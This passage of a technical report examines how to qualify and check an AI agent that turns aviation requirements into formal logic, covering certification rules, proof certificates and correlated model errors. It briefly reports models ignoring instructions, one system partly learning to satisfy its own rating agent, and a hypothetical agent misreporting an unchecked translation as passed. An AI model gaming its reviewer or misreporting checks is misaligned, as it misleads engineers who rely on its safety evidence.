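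Independence is hard to show because requirements from one aircraft project share authors, vocabulary and sentence patterns, so the agent may get many of them right or wrong together. In an extreme case, 30,000 requirements might consist of 300 groups of 100 near-copies. Passing all of them would then count as only 300 independent cases and would rule out only error rates above about 1%. Reading the requirements may not reveal the groups, because sentences that look different to a person can cause the same mistake in a model. Running the same requirements again doesn't add independent cases, and once the output is repeatable, it adds no information.

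The sample also has to resemble future use. Suppose the agent always misreads one construction, which appears in 1 of every 50,000 requirements the team draws from. The team has a 55% chance of seeing no errors in 30,000 cases. If an engineer on the next project uses that construction in 1 of every 100 requirements, the agent's error rate there will be at least 1%. Published requirements are a poor substitute for real ones, since the model may have seen them in training. Even with a good sample, the results apply only to the version of the agent the team tested.

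### Aviation's document rules for the agent's instructions

Zietsman accepts that DO-178C breaks down for the model itself and proposes applying its principles to the agent's written instructions instead. A system prompt, or the AGENTS.md file that a coding agent reads before it starts work, is a fixed text. A reviewer can examine it even if the agent's output varies. Zietsman takes three requirements from aviation:

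- Every claim in the document must be linked to a way of checking it, as DO-178C links software requirements to tests.
- The document must state when it stops being valid, just as DO-330 limits when a team can reuse evidence about a tool.
- The document must define in advance what evidence will be sufficient.

An instruction to "translate requirements accurately" would meet none of these. A better instruction for the valve agent might name the versions of the model and the verifier, require a new review when either changes, and require an engineer to compare each formula with its requirement.

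Five language models rated 34 real instruction and governance documents against Zietsman's seven criteria. Thirty-two scored below 3.5 out of 7, and none of the 34 stated when it would expire. Zietsman designed the criteria and acknowledges that using them to find a gap is circular. There is also no data yet showing that agents with low-scoring documents fail more often. The expiry finding is the most convincing because it depends least on how generously a rater scores.

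Such rules would make it easier to notice that someone had changed the model or used it for a new purpose, but they would not make the translation faithful. Zietsman concedes that an agent may not follow even a complete document, and GPT-5 sometimes ignored its instructions in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

### Where the authorities stand

In a paper for the civil aviation directors of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

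This is close to the existing rule in DO-178C and would give much the same result for the valve agent as the table above. The word "independently" suggests that an agent's review of its own formula would not count. EASA also warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system too much or too little. The paper is a contribution to international discussion, not a regulation, and it doesn't explain how to qualify a language model.

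EASA's more detailed guidance is unfinished. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as well as symbolic AI and systems that can operate with no human present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft also covers large language models and would allow off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on how critical the application can be. The concept paper isn't binding, and it mainly concerns AI that performs aviation tasks. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists separate work on trustworthy AI tools, planned for 2024 to 2027, alongside EASA's rulemaking.

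That rulemaking doesn't yet cover language models. EASA's formal proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA will extend the framework to generative AI later and planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards such area-specific requirements.

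In its roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls for introducing AI within existing aviation safety requirements and treating it "as a tool, not a human", with clear responsibility for the results. "Tool" has its everyday meaning here and doesn't imply that the AI is qualified. In *BWB and AI* (2026), an analysis of AI-based aircraft design, the consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule or advisory circular on the subject. It expects the FAA to hold AI output to the same requirements as any other design data.

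The FAA's rules for its own staff are similarly cautious. Its notice *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services* allows employees to use only approved generative AI software. According to Autonomy Global's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, the notice also requires a person to review all output for validity, accuracy and completeness.

New industry standards will not settle the question soon. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the first standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

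The first edition will probably exclude the valve agent. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on an earlier draft, that edition covers only models that are trained by supervised learning and don't change after deployment. Language model agents are usually trained partly by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second edition. The draft also covers nothing above level C, and the valve controller is level A. It applies to machine learning inside aeronautical systems, not to tools that help engineers develop them.

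ISO 22440, a draft standard from outside aviation on functional safety and AI, is more directly relevant. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

For now, practitioners rely on human review. Charrier, of the software company Wind River, concludes that a person has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Seres calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs" and recommends labelling everything a language model generates and recording whether someone has reviewed it. Seres's company, Astra Labs, sells software for this kind of work, but the recommendation follows from the classification. Without such records, a formula the agent drafted could become a specification without anyone checking it, and the team might not realise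 that the agent now needs qualification.

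## Can a small checker or a second tool replace trust in the first?

An aviation team doesn't have to qualify a tool if it verifies everything the tool produces. A small program can do this for a solver or a model checker by validating a certificate for each answer. Sometimes a second, independently built tool can do it by repeating the job. Both methods work less well for an agent's translation of an English requirement, because nobody can issue a certificate for the translation and a second agent often makes the same mistakes.

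### Qualifying the checker instead of the model checker

Few formal-methods tools had been qualified when NASA, encouraged by the FAA, set out to learn whether qualification was feasible. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, the aerospace company Rockwell Collins led one study from 2014 to 2016 in partnership with the University of Iowa. The researchers chose Kind 2, the university's open-source model checker. It checks models written in Lustre, a language for controllers and other systems that read inputs and compute outputs in a repeating cycle.

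*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) describes two case studies of the model checker Kind 2. One produced a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. The other left Kind 2 unqualified and investigated whether a team could instead qualify a separate program that checks the certificate Kind 2 issues with each proof. The qualification was a simulation, so it doesn't show that an aviation authority would accept either approach.

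Qualifying the checker instead of Kind 2 doesn't lower the required qualification level. Both programs can miss errors but can't introduce them, so for level A software either one needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team relies on the proof to drop other checks. But the checker is far smaller, and it can stay the same when the team updates Kind 2. Its small size helps most at TQL-4, where the team needs evidence about the tool's internal design.

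### What the certificate contains

Suppose the engineer redesigns the valve controller. The valve now starts closed, can open only in maintenance mode, and closes automatically if the plant leaves that mode. The pump can start or stop at any time. The rule is still that, outside maintenance mode, the valve must be closed whenever the pump is running.

We can't prove the rule just by showing that it holds at the start and that no single step can break it, because a step can break it from a state the rule allows. If the valve is open, the pump is stopped and the plant is in normal mode, the rule holds, but starting the pump would break it. The controller can never reach that state, but the rule alone doesn't exclude it.

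Kind 2 therefore looks for a stronger statement, called an inductive invariant. Here it could be "if the valve is open, the plant is in maintenance mode". The invariant has to pass three checks:

1. **Base:** every starting state satisfies the invariant. The valve starts closed, so this holds.
2. **Step:** if a state satisfies the invariant, so does every state that can follow it. This holds because the valve opens only in maintenance mode and closes when the plant leaves it.
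3. **Implication:** every state that satisfies the invariant also satisfies the engineer's rule. If the valve is open only in maintenance mode, the same is true when the pump is running.

Let I(x) mean that x is a starting state, and T(x, x′) that the controller can go from x to x′ in one step. If φ is the invariant and P is the rule, the three checks are

I(x) implies φ(x)

φ(x) and T(x, x′) implies φ(x′)

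φ(x) implies P(x)

Some invariants carry over to the next state only if they have held in several states in a row. The certificate therefore consists of the invariant and a number, k. The base check covers the first k states, and the step check may assume that the invariant held in the previous k states. In the valve example, k is 1.

Finding an invariant can be hard, so the model checker Kind 2 runs several search methods at once. Checking an invariant is much simpler, and the checks are the same whichever method found it. *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* (Mebsout and Tinelli) describes how Kind 2 sends each check to the SMT solver CVC4 as a search for a counterexample. If none exists, CVC4 returns "unsatisfiable" with a proof. Kind 2 then combines these proofs into one, which a small program called the LFSC checker verifies.

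Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the checker's 5,300 lines of code and 444 lines of proof rules, but not Kind 2's search or CVC4, whose successor, cvc5, has more than 350,000 lines.

### What the certificates cost

Mebsout and Tinelli tested the process on Lustre models with properties that Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. They produced and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of the models. For about 60%, they also produced and checked a proof about Kind 2's translation of the model into logic. Most failures occurred because CVC4 couldn't yet produce the necessary proofs. The whole process took up to about ten times as long as proving the property alone.

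Kind 2 simplifies each certificate before checking it, because its search methods collect many facts that the proof doesn't need. This shrank the invariant for 42% of the models, by 74% on average, and in one case removed 236 of its 243 parts. It also lowered k for 11% of the models, once from 36 to 2, which reduces the work in the base check because that work grows with the square of k.

A proof could pass the checker and still have gaps. Where CVC4 couldn't justify a step, it used a rule called "trust_f", which can derive any formula. Mebsout and Tinelli's conference slides (2016) print the proof for a tiny model that detects when a signal switches on. In all three checks, CVC4's part of the proof uses trust_f to derive a contradiction directly, without any fact about the model. The same steps would also "prove" a false property, so for this model the user still has to trust CVC4.

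Mebsout and Tinelli expected these gaps to disappear as CVC4 improved. But *Proof Certificates*, in the documentation for a later version of Kind 2 that uses cvc5, says proofs still contain gaps by default. An option makes the gaps smaller, but the proofs become orders of magnitude larger and take much longer to produce. Tinelli's *Scalable Proof Production and Checking in SMT* names speed and incomplete coverage as the main historical obstacles to getting proofs from SMT solvers. A team that relied on the checker would need it to reject proofs with gaps, or at least report the gaps.

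### Checking the translation with a second front end

The certificate described so far covers Kind 2's internal version of the model, which Kind 2 produces by translating the model from Lustre into logic and simplifying it. A mistake in either step could lead to a valid proof about the wrong system, just as an agent's mistake in formalisation could.

Kind 2 checks its translation against that of JKind, another model checker for Lustre:

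1. Kind 2 and JKind each translate the same model and property into logic.
2. Kind 2 builds a combined system that feeds identical inputs to both translations.
3. It proves that, at every step, the property is true in one translation exactly when it is true in the other.
4. It issues a certificate for this proof, which goes through the same solver and checker.

The translations can look quite different. In Mebsout and Tinelli's example, the model's output starts at 1, which JKind writes as 10/10, and the two tools mark the first step in different ways. A text comparison would report these differences, but they don't affect the property. The translations can even disagree about the model's outputs, as long as they always agree on whether the property holds.

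Mebsout and Tinelli describe this as "some formal evidence" that the translation is trustworthy, and don't claim that it proves the translation correct. They have to assume that the two front ends don't share a defect, which the comparison would miss. The assumption is plausible because the Iowa team wrote Kind 2 in OCaml and a separate team at Rockwell Collins wrote JKind in Java. But both teams worked from the same definition of Lustre. If both had misread how Lustre rounds a negative number, for example, the translations would still agree and the certificate would still be valid.

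Industry compared two independent translations before Kind 2 did. Mebsout and Tinelli cite Prover Technology's toolchain and the Systerel Smart Solver, both from companies that supply verification tools for railway signalling. These toolchains require a closer match than Kind 2, which compares only the property. The model checker Cubicle adds redundancy at a later stage by having several solvers and theorem provers check its certificates.

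A program that runs these checks has to determine which proofs it received. According to Kind 2's documentation, the LFSC checker prints "success" three times if the proofs about the property and the translation are both valid, but only once if Kind 2 produced just the proof about the property. The return code, which other programs often use to decide whether a command worked, is 0 in both cases. An agent that looked only at the return code could report that the translation had passed a check when it had not been checked.

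### When two tools count as different

In aviation, Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* examines when a second tool can reduce the need to qualify the first. Two tools that do the same job are dissimilar if their makers have taken measures to stop them from producing the same error. Pothon describes several conditions:

- Neither tool can change the other's output.
- The tools have a low risk of common errors, for example because separate people developed them or because they use different technical methods.
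- They don't share components such as libraries. Using the same programming language may also be a problem, because a bug in its compiler could affect both tools.

A second tool can then change the required levels. For level A software, Pothon suggests the following.

| What the tool does | One tool | Two dissimilar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the source code | TQL-1 | Main generator unqualified, second generator and comparer together at TQL-5 |
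| Proves a property, and the team drops other checks | TQL-4 | Both at TQL-5 |
| Proves a property, and the team keeps the other checks | TQL-5 | One at TQL-5, the other unqualified |

This approach seems to reduce qualification work most for code generators. The main generator writes the code that will run on the aircraft, a second generator writes another version from the same design, and a comparer looks for differences. Together, the second generator and the comparer can miss an error but can't insert one into the aircraft's code, so they need only TQL-5.

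This arrangement earns less certification credit than a qualified generator, because the team still has to run all the later tests. Even if the two versions agree, the code may not meet its requirements, and comparing them can't establish how long the code takes to run. The team also has to specify every kind of error that the comparer must detect, for every design the generator accepts, which may be harder than specifying a generator. Pothon finds the method more useful for simple output, such as configuration files.

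If the team wants the proof to replace other checks as well, it can use two proof tools and qualify both at TQL-5. This avoids TQL-4, which requires information that a commercial vendor may not provide. If the proof replaces only one check, a second tool doesn't help, because the team still has to qualify one of them. According to Pothon, unqualified tools earn no credit, however many there are ("n x 0 = 0 for any n"). Some projects have still been able to use two unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing files.

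Pothon concludes that the benefits are generally very low. This is one practitioner's opinion, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject without reaching a consensus. The standards don't specify how far a second tool can lower the required level, so a team has to agree on that with the certification authority.

Verification often involves a chain of tools, each of which uses the previous one's output. NASA funded a second study over the same period, led by Kestrel Technology with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies. In it, Bush, Oglesby and colleagues investigated ways to reduce the risk in chains of formal-methods tools. Their final report also describes simulated qualifications of two tool sets, the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analyser CodeHawk.

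Kind 2 also works in a sequence of steps, from the front end through the invariant search to the solver and the checker. An agent adds a step at the start that takes English as input.

### Would a second agent catch the mistake?

Certificates work just as well when an agent calls the tool. The LFSC checker can validate Kind 2's proof whoever wrote the system model, but it can't check whether that model and the property match what the engineer meant.

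A team could instead copy the arrangement with JKind by having two agents translate the same requirement and a solver compare their formulas. But English has no exact definition like the one both Lustre front ends must follow, so matching formulas would show only that both agents read the requirement in the same way.

Two runs of the same model don't meet Pothon's conditions, because they share every component. Models from different companies have different weights, but their makers train them on overlapping text, which a team usually can't inspect. Since the team can't show that the models are dissimilar, it has to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

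Language models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

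The same study shows why a second model asked to review an answer can overrate it. When one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one.

Some wrong answers are common across all models, so a baseline that assumes models pick wrong answers at random underestimates how often they will agree. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models' answers to each question to estimate the expected agreement. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected.

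Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail more independently. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models whose answers to open-ended questions were most similar in meaning scored 0.141, and the least similar pairs scored 0.139, so differences in meaning did not help identify such models. Their other measure used a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in how two models put text together. The pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167, and those with the least similar scored 0.086. Nobody has yet tested whether choosing models by this measure makes a team of models more reliable.

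*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

### What voting among programs achieves

N-version programming applies the same idea to human programmers. Several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this by giving 27 programmers the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically independent.

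*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening ran on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Changing the programming language or the agent didn't remove the overlap.

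Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% had no failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 short programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 to 0.91. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so rewording an agent's instructions is a poor way to get an independent second check.

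None of these studies tested translations of requirements into formulas, but an illustration shows what such overlap could mean for the valve engineer's team. Suppose two agents each translate 1,000 requirements and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2.5 requirements. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on

1,000 × (0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 26

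If their formulas match in 60% of those cases, about 16 wrong formulas pass the comparison. That is about a third of the 50 that would pass with one agent alone, but more than six times as many as could pass if the agents' errors were independent. An engineer would also have to review the 58 other requirements on which the agents disagreed.

The 60% comes from questions with only three wrong answers. A formula can be wrong in many more ways, so two careless slips would rarely match. Matching errors are more likely when the sentence is misleading. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which were the same for every agent. If "only in maintenance mode" leads one agent to misread the valve rule, it may well lead a second agent to the same wrong formula.

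## How can the agent's translation be checked?

Two agents that produce the same formula may both have misread the engineer, and a solver can't detect this. It can prove that one formula follows from another, but the engineer's intention isn't a formula. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) states, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence." To prove a match, someone would first have to write the intention in logic, and the same doubt would then apply to that second formula.

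Other checks can still provide evidence by breaking one large question about meaning into smaller, easier ones, or by showing the engineer concrete situations to judge.

### A formula doesn't have to match exactly

Acar and Goldweber of Amazon Web Services point out that most uses of a formula need it to match the user's intention in only one direction. A formula is sufficient if everything that meets it also meets the intention, and necessary if the reverse is true.

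In the valve example, v again means that the valve is open, p that the pump is running, and m that the plant is in maintenance mode. Let h mean that the pressure is high.

| Formula | In words | Safe to enforce | Safe to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| not (v and p) | The valve is never open while the pump runs | yes | no |
| (v and p) implies m | The engineer's rule | yes | yes |
| (v and p and h) implies m | The engineer's rule, but only at high pressure | no | yes |
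| (v and m) implies p | The agent's misreading | no | no |

"Never open while the pump runs" is a sufficient condition for the engineer's rule. If a verifier proves that a controller meets it, the controller also meets the engineer's rule. But the condition can cause false alarms. The redesigned controller in the previous section can have the valve open and the pump running in maintenance mode, so it follows the engineer's rule but fails this stricter one.

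Any controller that follows the engineer's rule also follows the high-pressure version, so someone checking another part of the plant, such as the pipes, can safely assume the high-pressure version holds. But proving that the controller satisfies this version doesn't prove that it follows the engineer's rule, because a controller that opens the valve in normal operation while the pump runs at low pressure would also pass.

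### Ordering the candidates by strength

In Acar and Goldweber's method, a language model writes several candidate formulas. A solver groups the equivalent ones and works out which formulas imply which others. It thus builds an entailment graph, with arrows from stronger formulas, which allow fewer states, to weaker ones. Among the valve formulas, "never open while the pump runs" is the strongest, followed by the engineer's rule and then the high-pressure version. The agent's misreading neither implies any of these nor follows from them.

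Let A be a stronger formula and B a weaker one. They disagree about the states that B allows and A forbids:

D = B and not A

Two searches use these differences, and both ignore states that the context rules out.

- **Downward search:** suppose A is sufficient. If the user's intention allows every state in D, then B is sufficient too, because A already covers all the other states that B allows.
- **Upward search:** suppose B is necessary. If the user's intention forbids every state in D, then A is necessary too.

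The downward search ends at the weakest sufficient candidates (the sufficient frontier), and the upward search ends at the strongest necessary ones (the necessary frontier).

For the valve, the downward search starts at "never open while the pump runs". The engineer's rule also allows the valve to be open while the pump runs in maintenance mode. The engineer accepts all those states, so the search moves down to the engineer's rule. The high-pressure version would also allow the valve to be open while the pump runs in normal operation when the pressure isn't high. The engineer forbids those states, so the search stops.

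The upward search starts at the high-pressure version and moves up to the engineer's rule, because the engineer forbids every state where the two differ. It stops there because "never open while the pump runs" would rule out states the engineer accepts. Both searches end at the engineer's rule, so that rule is sufficient and necessary.

If the agent had never written the engineer's rule, the searches would stop at the first and third formulas and leave unsettled the states with an open valve, a running pump, and either maintenance mode or pressure that isn't high. Acar and Goldweber call the formula for this gap the ambiguity residue. It suggests questions for the engineer, such as whether the valve may be open while the pump runs in maintenance mode. Until the engineer answers, the first formula is still safe to enforce.

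### What the guarantee assumes

In Acar and Goldweber's system, a language model called the entailment oracle decides whether the intention allows or forbids the states in D. It reads the English requirement and its context, describes the two formulas and their difference in English, and looks for a counterexample. It answers each question five times, and the search takes the step only if most answers are yes.

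The oracle is sound if every step it approves is correct, and complete if it approves every correct step. Acar and Goldweber prove two main results about it:

- If the oracle is sound, every formula on the sufficient frontier is safe to enforce and every formula on the necessary frontier is safe to rely on, however poor the candidates are.
- If the oracle is also complete, the frontiers contain the weakest sufficient and strongest necessary formulas among the candidates.

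Therefore, only a wrong approval can make the result unsafe. A wrong refusal stops a search early, leaving a requirement stricter than necessary or an assumption weaker than it could be.

Soundness is defined relative to a faithful formal version of the requirement, which nobody has. If the language model consistently mistranslates "only", the theorem still applies, but to the mistranslated requirement.

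Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs in Lean, with no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean version covers both searches and shows that they always finish and reach the same frontiers, regardless of the order in which they visit the formulas. It treats formulas as elements of an arbitrary Boolean algebra, so the results aren't specific to cloud computing. The proofs show only that a sound oracle gives safe results, so experiments are still needed to test whether a particular language model is sound.

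The program also skips a step of the proven method, in which the oracle must approve each formula before a search starts from it. The program instead assumes that every candidate with nothing stronger above it is sufficient. The agent's misreading of the valve rule is such a candidate, so the downward search would start from it unchecked.

### Results on cloud security rules

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for configuring AWS services. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidates for each rule and also served as the oracle. The researchers deployed compliant and non-compliant configurations on AWS to find out what each rule actually allows.

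For 44 of the rules, all ten candidates were equivalent, so every method chose the same formula. That agreement doesn't prove the formula right, since one model wrote all ten and could have repeated the same mistake. The table shows the other 20 rules.

| How the system chose a formula | Matched the expert's choice | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejected every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
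| Language model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest group of equivalent candidates | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same oracle, one question per whole formula | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row suggests that the smaller questions account for the better results. That test used the same model and oracle, but the oracle judged each formula as a whole, and for six rules it rejected every candidate, including the correct one. However, with no unsafe choices in only 20 cases, the true rate of unsafe choices could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence).

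One of the rules shows that the most common translation can be wrong. It requires logging for all "methods", or types of request, in part of a web service. Four of the ten candidate formulas required logging for any methods that exist, which a service with no methods satisfies automatically. Another three also required that at least one method exist. AWS treats a service with no logging configured as a violation, so the more common formula was unsafe. The entailment graph led to the stricter formula, and the ambiguity residue was exactly the case of a service with no methods.

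A larger test added altered versions of the rules and asked for ten deliberately different candidates. In 152 cases, the candidates were not all equivalent. An audit found 13 unsafe choices:

- In 10 cases, no candidate was sufficient. The system should have reported this, but it returned a formula that was too weak because of the missing check on starting formulas.
- In 3 cases, the oracle approved a step it should have refused. Two involved an encryption setting that must be "ENABLED", where the oracle also accepted "enabled", which doesn't turn encryption on. In the third, it took the remark "(Node.js and Python only)" to limit where the rule applied, which let through configurations in other languages that don't work.

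The system was therefore safe in 139 of the 152 cases (91%), or 149 (98%) if the ten cases without a good candidate count as refusals to answer. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers inspected only the choices that Claude Opus 4.6 had flagged. In the smaller study, the same model accepted 75% of the choices made by majority vote, while the human expert accepted 44%.

Safety alone is also easy to achieve. A system that required all ten candidates to hold would have passed the automatic safety check in all 152 cases, but it would have rejected many acceptable configurations. The 18 exact matches in the smaller study are better evidence that the method is useful.

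Acar and Goldweber also tested the oracle's soundness directly, using the expert's formulas as the intended meaning. Of the 30 steps the oracle had approved, the solver confirmed 22, refuted one and could not decide seven. In the refuted step, the oracle checked two cloud functions one at a time and failed to detect that the second broke the rule. This mistake didn't affect the final choice.

### What other checks can catch

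Other methods differ in the errors they can detect and in who, or what, judges the meaning.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss | Who judges the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard formulas that don't give exactly one answer | Contradictory or missing premises | A consistent misreading | Nobody |
| Compare several formulas | Slips that vary between attempts | A misreading that most attempts share | A vote or a language model |
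| Have other agents correct the formula | Dropped, altered or added conditions | Errors the reviewing model overlooks | A language model |
| Translate the formula back into English | Reversed or missing conditions | Errors that the back-translation hides | A language model or a person |
| Try the formula on concrete cases | Errors that change a tested case | Errors in untested cases | Whoever supplies the right answers |
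| Have a person review a short specification | Misreadings that look wrong in plain words | Conditions the reviewer also forgets | A person |

### Discarding and comparing formulas

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a multiple-choice question should have exactly one right answer. A language model writes a plan in English and turns it into a program, which a solver uses to test every answer option. The system discards the program unless exactly one option fits. It repeats the whole process up to 20 times and takes a majority vote among the remaining programs.

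On 230 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4 got 45% right by voting over 20 attempts, and 78% when the system also discarded bad programs. Of 51 remaining failures, the system had discarded every program in 19 and returned a wrong answer in 32. In half of those 32, a correct program had survived but lost the vote.

Repairing programs until they run can lower accuracy. In a test of GPT-4o with one attempt per question, allowing a third round of repairs slightly increased the share of programs that ran, but accuracy fell from 46% to 37%.

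Newer models do much better on these puzzles. With Draft-and-Prune, GPT-5.2 reached 94% and Gemini 3 Flash 96%. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95% with Draft-and-Prune and about 96% without a solver. These percentages measure how often the final answer was correct, not how often the formulas were faithful.

Checking for a single answer would do little to catch the agent's misreading in the valve example, because a verifier normally gives one verdict on any well-formed rule, even a mistranslated one. The check would at least reveal contradictory premises.

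In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), several language models translate a requirement about events over time into formulas, a program finds where the formulas differ in meaning, and the models revise them until they converge. Accuracy was 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered datasets. The researchers had removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so these scores are weak evidence of accuracy on requirements that are open to several readings.

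### Correction by other agents

Sage, the system by Hirtz and colleagues, reduced how often models wrote guessed answers into theorems. It divides formalisation among four agents. The first identifies the question, the second separates the problem's conditions from its goal, the third writes the Lean statement and the fourth assembles the file. A rating agent then compares the statement with the English original and lists anything missing, wrong or added. A correcting agent receives this list along with Lean's error messages.

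Hirtz and colleagues counted a statement as successful if Lean compiled it and an outside language model, Gemma 4 31B, approved it four times out of four.

| Problems, given without solutions | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 competition problems | 50.3% | 73.3% |
| 175 International Mathematical Olympiad problems with no earlier Lean version in a community archive | 60.0% | 87.4% |

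A model fine-tuned for this task managed 10.3% and 19.4% on the Olympiad problems.

Sage seems to partly learn to satisfy its own rating agent. When the competition problems came with solutions, adding the rating agent's comments to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that passed the rating agent's test from 75% to 94%, but the share that passed the outside judge rose only from 75% to 77%. Without solutions, the comments helped more, raising the share that passed the outside judge from 43% to 50%.

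Neither judge is fully reliable. The outside judge often rejected Sage's statements for leaving the answer open, even though the problem asked for an unknown value, so the scores it gave Sage may be too low. The rating agent's test matched the judgments of three human Lean annotators on only 71% of 45 drafts chosen to include many subtle errors. On two larger public datasets, it was right 86% and 89% of the time.

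### Translating the formula back into English

A second language model can translate the formula back into English so that a person or another model can compare it with the original request. A literal back-translation of the agent's valve formula would be "in maintenance mode, the pump runs whenever the valve is open", and the engineer would probably notice the error.

But *FOL-Proof* points out that the back-translation can preserve the original error. A model might turn the faulty formula into "the valve may be open while the pump runs only in maintenance mode", because that sounds like a sensible rule. The comparison would then find no difference. A program that translates by fixed rules avoids this, although its output may be harder to read.

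*FOL-Proof* checks the translation without using a language model. It analyses the English sentence with a hand-built grammar, derives every reading the grammar supports, and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the agent's formula is equivalent to one of them. If it finds no match, it rejects the formula only when it has examined every reading, and otherwise abstains. When it filtered formulas for reasoning problems, every answer that passed the filter was correct, but that score excludes the problems on which it abstained.

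Accepting any legitimate reading is sensible for a general-purpose tool, because human audits have found that up to 48% of sentences in such datasets have more than one. But it is a weakness when the user means a particular reading. *FOL-Proof* would accept the faulty valve formula if the grammar allowed the agent's interpretation of "only".

The grammar can also help language models repair faulty translations. They fixed 4.8% without feedback, 22.8% with feedback, and 62.6% when the system also showed them the closest reading from the grammar.

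### Concrete cases and human review

The engineer doesn't need to read logic to say whether a particular situation is acceptable. The engineer's rule and the agent's misreading each forbid one of the eight combinations of valve, pump and mode, so they disagree about only two. The engineer's answer about either of those would expose the error, but a combination picked at random would do so only a quarter of the time. With 30 true-or-false variables there are more than a billion combinations, so it matters which ones the engineer sees. If the agent has written several formulas, a solver can look for a situation on which they disagree. According to Acar and Goldweber, Barnaby and colleagues have built a similar system for programs, and it asks users multiple-choice questions. Comparing candidates can't reveal a mistake that they all share.

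Tests should also include situations the formula should forbid, because a formula that is too weak passes every test of situations it should allow.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow that writes specifications for the libraries a program uses, generates tests for them and proves that the specifications agree with the tests. The user can then review both and correct mistakes. According to the paper, this should not be called end-to-end verification, because some of the translations have no formal backing.

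A reviewer needs wording that makes the meaning obvious. The engineer's rule is equivalent to "in normal operation, the valve is never open while the pump runs", which is much harder to misread than a sentence with "only" near the end. People also seem good at telling possible meanings apart. Acar and Goldweber cite a 2023 study in which judges accepted 90% of the interpretations that people wrote for ambiguous sentences and 32% of GPT-4's. Current models may have narrowed that gap.

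Formal code is harder to review than a plain-language version of it, and the CLEVER audit found that people leave many errors in formal code. But if a language model wrote the plain-language version, the reviewer also depends on that version being accurate.

### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that combines several of these methods. It is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which companies use to screen the output of language models. For example, a company can check whether its chatbot's answers about employee leave agree with its leave policy.

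AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the process:

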